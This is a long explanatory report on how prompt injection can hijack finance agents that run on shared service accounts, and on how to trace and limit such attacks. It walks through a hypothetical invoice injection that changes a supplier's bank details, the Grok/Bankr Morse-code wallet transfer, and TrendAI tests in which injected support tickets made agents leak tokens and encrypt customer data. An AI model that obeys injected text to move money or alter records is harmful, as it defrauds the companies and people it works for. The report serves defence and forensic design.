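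When Sublime tested the email on several models, some never revealed the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others recognized the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent reports no loss. The attacker had evidently thought about how invoices move through a company and written the email for both a person and an agent, so that either could advance the fraud.

### A loss that did happen

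The best-documented loss involved cryptocurrency. On 4 May 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to take three billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. Estimates of their value range from about $150,000 to $200,000.

The wallet came from Bankr, a service that creates one for every X account that interacts with it and accepts transfer instructions in ordinary language. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's team confirming that a "prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". The transfer is visible on a public blockchain.

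According to BeInCrypto, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. Then, by most accounts, the attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain instruction to Bankr's bot, which sent the tokens.

The Morse code message is less certain than the transfer. The attacker deleted the post, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that nobody has recovered its exact text. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also says that most of the sequence "reportedly" happened.

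An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack. The developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software, and have since added a stricter one. Bankr's founder said about 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing DRB holders called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after being identified. If the remaining 20% is never returned, the loss will be about $30,000 to $40,000.

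This case shows that an attacker can use an injection to take real money without stealing a key. Like the invoice example, it is a confused deputy attack. Grok's wallet was a much easier target than a company's accounts, because anyone on X could write to Grok and, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The transfer also went through immediately, whereas a change to a supplier's record moves no money until the next payment run.

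A larger loss may not have involved an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated this as an error. A limit on the amount the agent could send would have helped whether it was hijacked or confused.

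### Theft from company accounts

None of these cases involved theft from a company's ledger. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of a company losing money because injected text made an agent alter the company's financial records. The €48,200 example is therefore a plausible attack built from steps that researchers have tested separately, rather than a typical incident.

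Most of the injections that security companies find in email have a different purpose. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all the injections they had seen in real use were meant to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as safe. A researcher who had counted a few dozen such emails in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". When Microsoft (2026) searched email for instructions hidden in invisible characters, it instead found finance-themed phishing messages that used the same characters to get past filters.

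The lack of cases probably means this kind of theft is still rare. Security companies have a commercial interest in publicizing it, but so far they have mostly published demonstrations and failed or unconfirmed attempts. Few firms give their agents much autonomy, and many of the simpler attacks fail against current models.

But the public record would miss some cases. Companies often don't disclose payment fraud, and their ledgers, unlike a blockchain, are private. A company that did investigate would find changed bank details, a valid login and a payment to the wrong account, all of which also occur in ordinary invoice fraud. The company might never learn about the injection unless someone had kept the original file or the text that the agent read.

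## How a shared account enlarges what a hijacked agent can do

The €48,200 attack depended on permission to edit supplier records. The invoice agent never needed that permission, but it had it because the company had granted it to the shared AP-INTEGRATION account for other users' work.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

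The billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy looked for faulty code and found none. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, and "became wrong" only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. A rule against that one file name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare couldn't block the whole directory without also blocking people who had good reason to write there. Hardy concluded that the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one to use.

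*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so nobody has to choose a key. The compiler only named a file, and the operating system allowed the write because one of the compiler's permissions covered it. The paper points out that the compiler was entitled to that access but used it for the wrong purpose.

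The parts of Hardy's story correspond closely to the invoice attack:

| At Tymshare | In accounts payable |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The invoice agent |
| A customer's choice of output file | Hidden text on an invoice |
| Permission to write anywhere in SYSX | The permissions of AP-INTEGRATION |
| Keeping statistics, the reason for the permission | Entering invoices, the reason the agent has a login |
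| The billing file | The supplier's bank details |

An agent is easier to misuse than the compiler was. The customer could choose only where the compiler wrote, while injected text can also influence which tool the agent calls.

Tymshare's first remedy is also harder to apply to an AI agent. Tymshare let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, so an attempt to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. That worked because the compiler's code was written in separate parts, and a programmer knew which part served the customer. A hijacked model may treat the attacker's text as part of the clerk's request, so it could easily specify the wrong authority.

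### Why the access check succeeds

When the agent asks to change the bank details, the accounting system correctly finds that the key is valid, that it belongs to AP-INTEGRATION, and that this account may edit supplier records. *Confused Deputy*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, makes the same point about Hardy's compiler. The system checks whether the compiler can write to the billing file, and the check succeeds.

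*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) gives a customer-service example. A support ticket contains an instruction to look up another customer's details and include them in the reply. The agent complies, and its token permits the lookup.

The damage depends on what AP-INTEGRATION is allowed to do. Stronger authentication, such as a longer key or one replaced daily, would not limit it, because it gives better assurance only that a request comes from that account, and the hijacked agent's requests do.

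### The union of everyone's permissions

Suppose n users (agents, programs and people) share one account, and user i needs permissions Pᵢ. The account must hold every permission that any of them needs, the union U = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ. The accounting system can identify only the account, so it checks every request against U. An attacker who hijacks user i therefore gets all of U, including the permissions that user i doesn't need, U \ Pᵢ.

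The eight users of AP-INTEGRATION might need the following permissions.

| User | Permissions needed |
|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read invoices, enter invoices, draft payments |
| Payment-matching agent | Read invoices, read bank transactions, mark invoices as paid |
| Refund agent | Read customer accounts, issue refunds |
| Nightly batch job | Read bank transactions, post journal entries |
| Four administrators | Read invoices, edit supplier bank details, release payments |

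The shared account combines ten permissions. The invoice agent needs only three of them but also gets the other seven, including permission to edit bank details and release payments. If the agent had had its own account with only the three it needs, the accounting system would have rejected the change of bank details, and the €48,200 would have gone to the supplier.

A shared account also gives an attacker more ways to gain each permission. None of the three agents needs to edit bank details, so with separate accounts an attacker could not edit them by hijacking any of the agents. With AP-INTEGRATION, hijacking any one of them could be enough. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, the chance that an attacker gained this permission through an agent would rise from zero to about 3%. The attacker can also pick the easiest target, which might be the matching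 agent, since anyone can give it text to read by sending the company two cents.

A shared account can gain permissions without anyone changing the agent. An invoice agent may be fairly harmless when the company connects it but become dangerous a year later, when someone adds a permission to the account for a new administrator. Tymshare's compiler "became wrong" in this way. Removing permissions is harder because nobody may remember which user needs them. Hardy saw new permissions create security holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions break programs that had worked.

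If every user needs the same permissions, as five copies of the same invoice agent would, U equals Pᵢ and sharing adds nothing to the agent's reach, though it still makes it harder to tell who acted. A hijacked agent also needs a tool to exercise a permission. If T is the set of actions its tools can perform, it can reach only T ∩ U, the actions in both sets. Giving the invoice agent only three narrow tools could therefore keep the other seven permissions out of reach. But a single general-purpose tool, such as one that sends any request to the accounting system, would make T large enough to include all seven.

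### Two approvals from one account

Many companies require one person to prepare a payment and another to release it, but AP-INTEGRATION can do both. If the accounting system checks only that an account has permission to release payments, a hijacked invoice agent can prepare a payment and then release it with the same key.

Some systems block an account from releasing payments it drafted. This rule would stop the agent from releasing its own drafts, but it would also stop an administrator from using AP-INTEGRATION to release a payment the agent had properly drafted. A company that drafts and releases payments through the same account must therefore have turned the rule off or never had it.

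*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure what the company has lost, by finding the smallest groups of participants who can bring about a given outcome, such as a completed payment. In its banking example, a case handler who can pay a client directly is a group of one. If the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the smallest group has two members. Sharing AP-INTEGRATION reduces that group to one again.

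The effect of a shared account is easy to miss because the finance department can do the same things as before. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a protected file. Codex could reach 597 of them in a mode that asks the user for approval and all 599 with full access, but the share it could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%.

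They also distinguish between adding a participant whose consent is necessary and adding one that can act alone. Each of the three agents on AP-INTEGRATION can act alone. The company could tell the matching agent to review the invoice agent's payments, but a hijacked invoice agent could still release them without that review.

### Four ways to give an agent access

A company can connect the invoice agent through a shared service account, the clerk's own login, a static API key that only the agent uses, or a separate identity with delegated authority. A static key stays the same until someone replaces it. With delegated authority, the agent acts for a particular clerk and has only the permissions the clerk has passed on for the task.

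| Access | Can a hijacked agent edit bank details or release payments? | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Yes, both | The needs of all eight users |
| Clerk's own login | Whatever the clerk can do | The clerk's whole job |
| Its own static API key | Only if the key allows it | The permissions chosen for the key |
| Its own identity with delegated authority | Not if the task excludes them | The overlap of the agent's role, the clerk's permissions and the task |

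In all four cases, the agent can still draft a payment to the wrong account, because drafting payments is its job.

When an agent runs under the login of the person who starts it, the risk depends on what that person is allowed to do. If a clerk can't release payments, neither can an agent using the clerk's login, but an agent using the finance director's login may be able to approve almost anything. The login may also give the agent access to email and shared files unrelated to invoices. NIST's *Back to the Future* says it is common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials, and warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and act with broad access.

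A separate API key stops the agent from using the other users' permissions, which is a big improvement if the key is narrow. NIST notes that API keys often give broad access to a service. Even a well-chosen key has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it combines the permissions for all of them. If an agent enters invoices every day and corrects supplier records twice a year, a hijacker can use it to change those records on any day. People also leave keys in configuration files and logs. If a hijacked agent can read those files, it may send the key to the attacker, who can then use it without the agent.

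Delegated authority is the most restrictive of the four because it can change with each request. When the clerk asks the agent to enter the morning's invoices, the agent receives permission to do only that. The benefit depends on someone defining the task narrowly, because permission to do "accounts payable work" would be nearly as broad as the shared account.

### When "read-only" is only a label

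A tool marked read-only may not stop an agent from changing data if the shared account behind it can write. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes a test on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The test used a connector with more than 100,000 downloads that was supposed to let agents read a database without changing it. The connector placed a read-only restriction around each query, but a query could contain text that ended the restriction. Because the connector's account could write, the database then carried out whatever commands followed.

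In the test, a support ticket containing injected instructions made an agent read secret access tokens and post them in a comment that the ticket's sender could see. The connector's flaw was already public, and its original version had been withdrawn in July 2025, but Docker still distributed a copy. Docker removed the copy after TrendAI reported the problem in January 2026.

A database enforces the account's permissions, regardless of how the tool is labeled. If the account had lacked write access, the same query would have produced an error. An account with only the write access the agent needed might still have allowed this leak, because the agent's job included posting comments. Denying the account access to the tokens, which the agent had no reason to read, would have been a better safeguard.

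In TrendAI's next test, an agent had to read support tickets and set their priority, but its account could change the whole database. Instructions injected into a ticket made the agent encrypt every customer's email address. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and the researchers needed seven versions of the injected text to get a reliable result, so the test is weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply. Limiting the account to changing the priority field would have prevented the damage with any model.

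Restricting an agent's tools can work if it closes every route to an outcome. Chen and colleagues examined the planning modes of two coding agents, which are meant for preparing work rather than carrying it out. OpenCode's planning mode blocked the usual file-editing tool but kept the command line, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removed the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76. A company that relies on tool restrictions has to check every remaining tool, including ones it adds later. If it removes a permission from the account instead, the restriction applies to every tool that uses the account.

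### How common sharing is

The most direct figures come from two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body. Companies that sell identity software for agents paid for both surveys and helped write the questions.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the more recent survey, which the software company Aembit sponsored. It surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked how their organizations typically represent an agent's identity when it acts, 52% chose an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a piece of software), 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity.

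Respondents could choose several answers, so the 43% is the share of organizations that use shared accounts for agents, not the share of agents that use them. When another question asked how an agent's access is typically determined, only 11% named a shared or generic account. Sharing therefore seems widespread but not the main arrangement in most organizations. The wider problem of excess permissions may be more common, since 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of these agreed only "somewhat".

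The earlier survey, sponsored by Strata Identity, collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 44% of respondents "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. Strata Identity's page, *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), describes the 44% as organizations that "rely on" static keys, although the figure includes those that were only planning to use them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also lists shared service accounts among the most common methods, but its summary gives no percentage. A static key may belong to a single agent, so the 44% does not measure sharing either.

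Postman, which sells tools for building and managing APIs, surveyed a much larger sample of more than 5,700 developers, architects and executives for its *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), but it measured worry rather than practice. 46% of developers were concerned that AI systems might share or leak API credentials.

These surveys support the claim that shared accounts are an ordinary way to connect agents. None of them reports figures for finance departments or for accounts that can write to a ledger, so they cannot show how many companies have an account like AP-INTEGRATION.

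Baron's survey found that 49% of organizations limit an agent's access by disabling the identity it uses. If an agent using AP-INTEGRATION were hijacked, disabling that account would also stop the nightly bank posting and lock out four administrators, so staff may hesitate while the agent is still making changes.

### Why firms still share accounts

Older software, licence fees and paperwork all encourage people to share accounts, and so does the work of setting up access for an agent. In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents estimated that implementing and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days, 27% estimated four days or more, and 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that shared accounts become a practical shortcut when the work takes several days. This is plausible, but respondents were not asked why they shared accounts.

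Responsibility for agent access is often unclear. Security teams were mainly responsible in 28% of organizations, developers in 21% and IT in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. A developer who wants to connect an agent quickly may reuse an existing key because it isn't clear who to ask for a new one.

NIST puts much of the blame on pressure to show a return on AI spending. A long-lived key is often the quickest way to get a trial working. If the trial goes well, the company may put the agent into regular use with the same key, since replacing it would delay something that already works.

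Most permission systems also encourage administrators to use a few broad accounts. Miller and colleagues explain that a system based on access lists needs an up-to-date list of every person or program that might appear on them. That is manageable for employees, who come and go slowly, but hard for programs that start and stop all the time, so administrators tend to group many programs under one account. Some agents exist for only a few minutes, so giving each one its own account is even less practical under such a system.

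Sometimes a separate account would not help much. Asthana writes in *Postman Passport* that companies often build APIs with broad access because they don't yet know how customers will use them and want to make adoption easy. Asthana was introducing a product meant to solve this problem, but the complaint matches NIST's description of API keys. A company that gets the invoice agent its own key may find that the accounting system offers only one kind of key, with the same permissions as the old one.

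## Why a shared account hides who acted

On 9 November, the supplier in the €48,200 example calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. Someone in the manufacturer's finance department opens the supplier's record and sees an unfamiliar account number. To learn how it got there, they need to answer five questions, but the accounting system's log has the answer to only one.

| Question | Answer in the example | Is it in the accounting log? |
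|---|---|---|
| Which account made the change? | AP-INTEGRATION | Yes |
| Which running agent (or other user) was behind the account? | The invoice agent | No |
| Which task was it working on? | Entering the morning's invoices | No |
| Whose authority was it using? | The clerk's | No |
| Which input caused the change? | Hidden text in an invoice | No |

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between the path of authority and the path of content. Here, authority passes from the clerk to the agent, while content passes from the invoice to the supplier's record. A company can have good records of one path and none of the other. The researchers conclude that few documented deployments reliably let someone trace an agent's action to a person, check that the action stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

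### One log entry, eight candidates

The entry for the change might look like this:

```
2026-10-06 09:14:22  AP-INTEGRATION  UPDATE supplier 20417 bank_account
address 10.20.4.17   session 88213
```

Everything in it is correct. But three agents, a nightly batch job and four administrators use AP-INTEGRATION, so the entry alone leaves eight candidates.

The time helps a little. The batch job runs at 2 a.m., which leaves seven candidates, unless someone restarted it by hand that morning.

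The network address could help more. Suppose 10.20.4.17 is the server that runs all three agents, and the administrators normally work from their own laptops. The candidates would then be the three agents and anyone who logged in to that server on 6 October, as administrators sometimes do to fix things. But many companies route requests through a gateway, a program that passes them on to the accounting system. The log then shows the gateway's address, which rules out nobody. The gateway may have logged where each request came from, but if the company keeps those logs for 30 days, it deleted the entry for this request four days before the supplier called.

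A session number identifies one period of connection after a login. If each program logs in separately, the session number may be the best clue in the entry, because the investigator can look up what else happened in session 88213. If the supplier's invoice was entered in the same session a few seconds later, the invoice agent is the obvious candidate. A gateway that keeps one session open for all the programs removes this clue too.

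The remaining evidence is the agent's own trace, the host's record of the model's calls and their results. A matching call at 09:14 would leave only one candidate. A missing trace proves nothing, because the company may have switched tracing off or kept only a sample. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) explains that developers may not foresee which log entries will matter after an attack, and that companies limit logging because it slows software down and captures private data.

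Gaps in a trace can also be hard to notice. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, took records of 48 agent runs on simple reconciliation tasks and deleted either the first call or every call from each. Records of repeated runs still matched perfectly, so comparing them did not reveal the gaps. Checking for required tool names caught half the gaps, and comparing each record with a second one made by the software that carried out the calls caught all of them.

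The accounting log could serve as a second record of the agent's actions if the agent had its own account. Every entry under that account should then match a call in the agent's trace, and an unmatched entry would mean that the trace is incomplete. With the shared AP-INTEGRATION account, an administrator may have made the unmatched entry.

If the company had given the agent the clerk's own login, the log would have pointed only to the clerk, who had asked just for some data entry. No downstream log can distinguish an agent's action from a person's if both use the person's credential (*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, 2026). That may be worse than having eight candidates, because the log entry looks conclusive.

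### Non-repudiation

Finance depends on non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops people from later denying what they did, because banks and companies act on payment instructions immediately and settle disputes afterwards. A bank that pays out €48,200 needs to show that its customer requested the payment, and a company that requires a manager's approval needs to show which manager gave it. NIST mentions financial transactions when it warns that shared credentials create gaps in accountability.

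A digital signature can provide this evidence, because only someone with the signing key could have produced it. But it identifies a single user only if nobody else has the key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for logging agents' actions, claims non-repudiation only as long as nobody has stolen the organization's signing key. A company that deliberately gives one key to eight users weakens the evidence in much the same way as theft would.

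The manufacturer may find it hard to deny to its bank that it sent the payment, since the instruction came from its own systems. If the manufacturer asks who changed the account number, each of the eight users can deny having done it.

An administrator who changed the bank details to steal the money could take advantage of this by pointing out that an agent with the same credential reads email from strangers, and that people are known to attack such agents. The administrator could even email in an invoice with a hidden instruction for investigators to find.

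Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake and blame a person for a change the agent made. Suppose an innocent administrator was connected to the server at 09:14, when the change was made, has often edited supplier records, and cannot prove what they were doing at that moment. The company suspends the administrator but leaves the invoice agent running, still exposed to malicious instructions in the invoices it reads.

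### Detecting and stopping the agent

Many companies use software that learns how each account normally behaves and flags unusual activity. The invoice agent's work doesn't involve changing bank details, so if it had its own account, its first attempt to do so would stand out. On AP-INTEGRATION, the administrators might make 40 such changes a month, and one more from the agent would raise the total by only 2.5%. The account is also active at 2 a.m. because of the batch job, and it issues refunds because of the refund agent. The software learns the combined behaviour of eight users, so almost anything one of them does looks normal. Making it more sensitive would mostly produce alerts about administrators' routine work.

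Since disabling AP-INTEGRATION would also lock out its other users, staff may prefer to replace the key. They then have to give the new key to every legitimate user. If they don't know who made the change, they will probably give the new key to the invoice agent too. The agent could repeat the change if the attacker sends another invoice, or if the agent saved the false bank details in its memory.

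### What separate accounts leave open

Suppose each agent has its own account, and the invoice agent is allowed to edit supplier records. The log entry for 09:14 now identifies the invoice agent. If the agent works for several clerks, the log may still not show whose request it was handling, and it doesn't show why the agent made the change. The agent may have followed hidden text in an invoice, the supplier may really have sent new bank details, or the model may have made a mistake.

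The company needs to know whether the model made a mistake or someone injected instructions, because the responses differ. After a mistake, the company has to fix or replace the agent. After an injection, it also has to find every other document from that sender and check what the agent did after reading them.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the exact context the model received, including the text that the host extracted from the invoice, since a printout of the page would show the correct bank details. The investigator also needs the tool calls and their results, including failed attempts. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends giving each run its own identifier and keeping retries separate, because a later success can obscure earlier attempts. The logs from that work contained errors that no attacker had caused. For some models, they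 recorded a temperature setting (which controls how much a model's output varies) of zero, although the software had never sent one. When the software rewrote some of the logs, it also replaced the tools' results with empty lists.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A hash of each document helps the investigator establish that the invoice in the evidence folder is the one the agent read. A shared task identifier, which travels with the clerk's request through the host and the gateway to the accounting system, lets the investigator join the logs without matching timestamps.

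Someone also has to keep the tables that explain the identifiers in an agent's records. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. In one run, the agent paid a bill and gave "in-3" as the basis for the payment, and a separate table linked "in-3" to the bill. The researchers withheld such tables and asked a Sonnet model which records the agent had cited. In 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the missing table, the model named a source without the evidence to support it. Twenty-two of those answers were correct guesses, but an investigator with the same files could not have told them from the four wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the tables, the model gave more properly supported answers.

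Finally, the records need tamper-evident storage, which makes later changes detectable. One method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

In a hash chain, changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. Whoever runs the log could still alter an entry and recompute the chain, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to somebody else, such as its auditor. A hash chain helps detect changes made after the software has written an entry, but not entries that were false when written.

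Companies may have to add much of this record-keeping themselves. *Right to History* (2026) examined several systems for running and controlling agents and found that none produced a lasting, tamper-evident record that an outsider could verify. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent on a reused service account changes suppliers' bank details, and investigators have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work from.

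### Tracing the change back to the invoice

With good records, an investigator can work backwards from the tool call. The software in *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It works out which actions the user's request could reasonably cover, then traces any other calls back through the agent's written reasoning to outside material.

In tests on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, the method 94% of the time found the exact log line where the injected text entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, other methods found the line 40% to 76% of the time, and general-purpose agents that only read the logs found it about 70% of the time. On logs without attacks, the method wrongly flagged 3.5% of legitimate steps.

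These results are good, but they depend on someone noticing the bad call, the attacker not having altered the logs, and the agent having written out its reasoning. When the researchers linked calls by their order in time instead of using that reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. In the €48,200 example, the clerk asked only for data entry, so the change of bank details should stand out. A false account number on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay would be harder to trace. AgentTracer lets such a bill supply the payee and the amount, so it would probably treat the payment as authorized.

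The investigator may also need to know which part of the software let the injected text in. Cai and colleagues describe an incident in which a research application used a poisoned document. The application's log narrowed the cause to its document store, but any of 1,518 function calls in the code could still have been the entry point. Their tool, Origin, found the right call in all eight incidents they studied. They designed it for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, and left agents that choose their own next step for future work.

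### Replaying the run

Tracing can show that the hidden text came before the change and contained an instruction to make it. To show that the text caused the change, an investigator has to restore the agent to its state just before the call, then run it many times with the text and many times without it. If the agent changes the bank details in 14 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, the text was very probably the cause.

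*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same logic to the steps of a run. The software keeps everything before a given step fixed, lets the model choose again at that step, and measures how often the harmful outcome still occurs. In Shah's example, an injection makes a customer-service agent issue a refund. The refund call only carries out a decision made in the previous step, so blaming the call would miss the cause.

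Choosing again at an early, irrelevant step also gives every later step another chance to go right, so early steps seem to matter when they don't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. When two steps cause harm only in combination, a second calculation divides the effect between them. In one test, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Shah had planted the cause in these artificial cases, so the method's accuracy on real incidents is unknown. The method also requires simulated tools, since a replay connected to the live accounting system could change the bank details again.

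Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the sentence responsible. One of their measures is how much less likely the action becomes when they remove a sentence s from the context:

Drop(s) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without s)

If the probability of changing the bank details fell from 60% to 0.2%, the drop would be log 300, or about 5.7. This method avoids many repeated runs, but it requires the model's probabilities, which the provider of a commercial model may not reveal. The researchers tested the method on only eight constructed cases with Llama 3.1, a model from 2024.

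A replay can diverge from the original run if it starts from an incomplete saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. When they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

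This test used no language model, so the software alone spoiled the replay. The final scores were the same in every case, so a check of the outcome would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's action to something in its history should run the experiment and report how closely an unaltered replay matches the original.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in 71 old recordings of failed runs. With the declared settings, 42 replayed faithfully, and 68 did when they reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the difference was in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 replayed faithfully with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

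According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), an exact replay requires the same code and settings, and a record of every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run. A company with all this can reconstruct what happened by feeding the recorded responses back in, but the model makes no new decisions during the replay. To find out what the model would have done without the hidden text, the company has to call it again, and by then the provider may have withdrawn that version.

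Models can also act differently each time they run the same case, so a single replay that takes a different path is weak evidence. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran 100 synthetic financial cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement on the final decision was 94–95%, but agreement on the full sequence of calls, with their inputs and results, was only 45–52%.

Rare injections may be impractical to reproduce. If a particular text works 1% of the time, an investigator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Yun and colleagues had one case suitable for a removal test. They ran it twice with the injected text and twice without, and the incident never recurred, so they learned nothing about the cause. Attacks that succeed in practice probably use texts with higher success rates than most, so the average one should take fewer runs to reproduce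 than the 1% example suggests.

Even a successful replay doesn't establish that there was an attack. A genuine notice from the supplier would also have caused the agent to change the bank details. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases in which an agent took the same authorized action, such as a transfer to Alice. The only difference was whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number. In all 24 pairs, a common measure of outside influence moved towards the range typical of attacks when the tool supplied the value. On average, it moved further than when the researchers replaced the action with one the user had not authorized. The manufacturer would still have to check what the clerk asked for and ask the supplier whether it had changed banks.

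### What it costs to keep the evidence

Storage is probably the smaller expense. If an agent handles 500 invoices a day with ten model calls each, and the average context is 200 kilobytes, saving every context in full takes about one gigabyte a day. A year of working days comes to 250 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Scanned documents increase the total, but storing repeated text only once reduces it considerably.

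Privacy is harder to deal with. The saved contexts contain bank details, emails and perhaps salaries, so they are more sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. More employees may also be able to read them than could open the original mailbox.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* deals with this by storing a hash of each call's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. The manufacturer could then check whether a suspected account number matches the one in the call, provided it knew the other arguments. An unauthorized reader with a list of likely account numbers could run the same check, so hashing gives short, predictable data only limited protection. As *Replayable Financial Agents* notes, a hash can reveal that something changed, but explaining the change requires the original content. The manufacturer could not learn what the invoice's hidden text said from a hash alone.

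A reasonable compromise is to keep the hashes for years and the full text for a shorter period, encrypted and accessible to only a few investigators. That period has to be longer than it takes to notice a fraud. The supplier in the example called 34 days after the change. If it had waited for a second missed monthly payment, keeping the text for 60 days might not have been enough.

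## Separate agent identities and delegated tokens

The manufacturer could replace AP-INTEGRATION by giving the invoice agent its own identity and a delegated token for each task. The token would identify the agent and the clerk, and allow only the actions required for the task. With this setup, the accounting system would have rejected the change to the supplier's bank details, and its log would have identified the agent that tried to make it. A hijacked agent could still have drafted a payment to the wrong account, because the token would have allowed drafts.

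### Replacing the shared account

The company first registers the agent in its employee directory. The entry gives the agent a unique name, a purpose, an owner and the widest set of permissions it may ever receive. The owner should be a named person, perhaps the head of accounts payable, who knows whether the agent still needs its access. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. For its planned project on agent identity, NIST is considering SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. With SCIM, the company could retire an agent without having to find each of its logins separately.

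Each running copy of the agent needs a way to prove which copy it is. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, and requires it to have exactly one identifier. It points to SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used system in which the identifier looks like a web address. When a copy starts, a service checks facts about it, such as which software it is and where it is running. If the facts match the company's policy, the service issues a credential that expires soon, usually with a private key the copy uses to prove its identity, so nobody has to paste a password into a configuration file.

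These checks cover the software around the model, but hidden text in an invoice changes only the model's context, so a hijacked agent still passes them all. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model access to any credential, so an injection can't make it reveal one.

The third step turns the clerk's authority into a token for the agent. It uses an extension of OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines the extension. The host sends the company's authorization server one token representing the clerk and another representing the agent, and specifies the service and permissions it is requesting. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token.

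Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. With delegation, the new token identifies the agent as acting for the clerk. With impersonation, it identifies only the clerk, so the accounting system's log is as misleading as if the agent had used the clerk's own login. A host that sends only the clerk's token can get only impersonation, so the manufacturer should configure its server to require the agent's token as well. The clerk's token can also list who may act for the clerk, which lets the server reject any other program that tries to use it.

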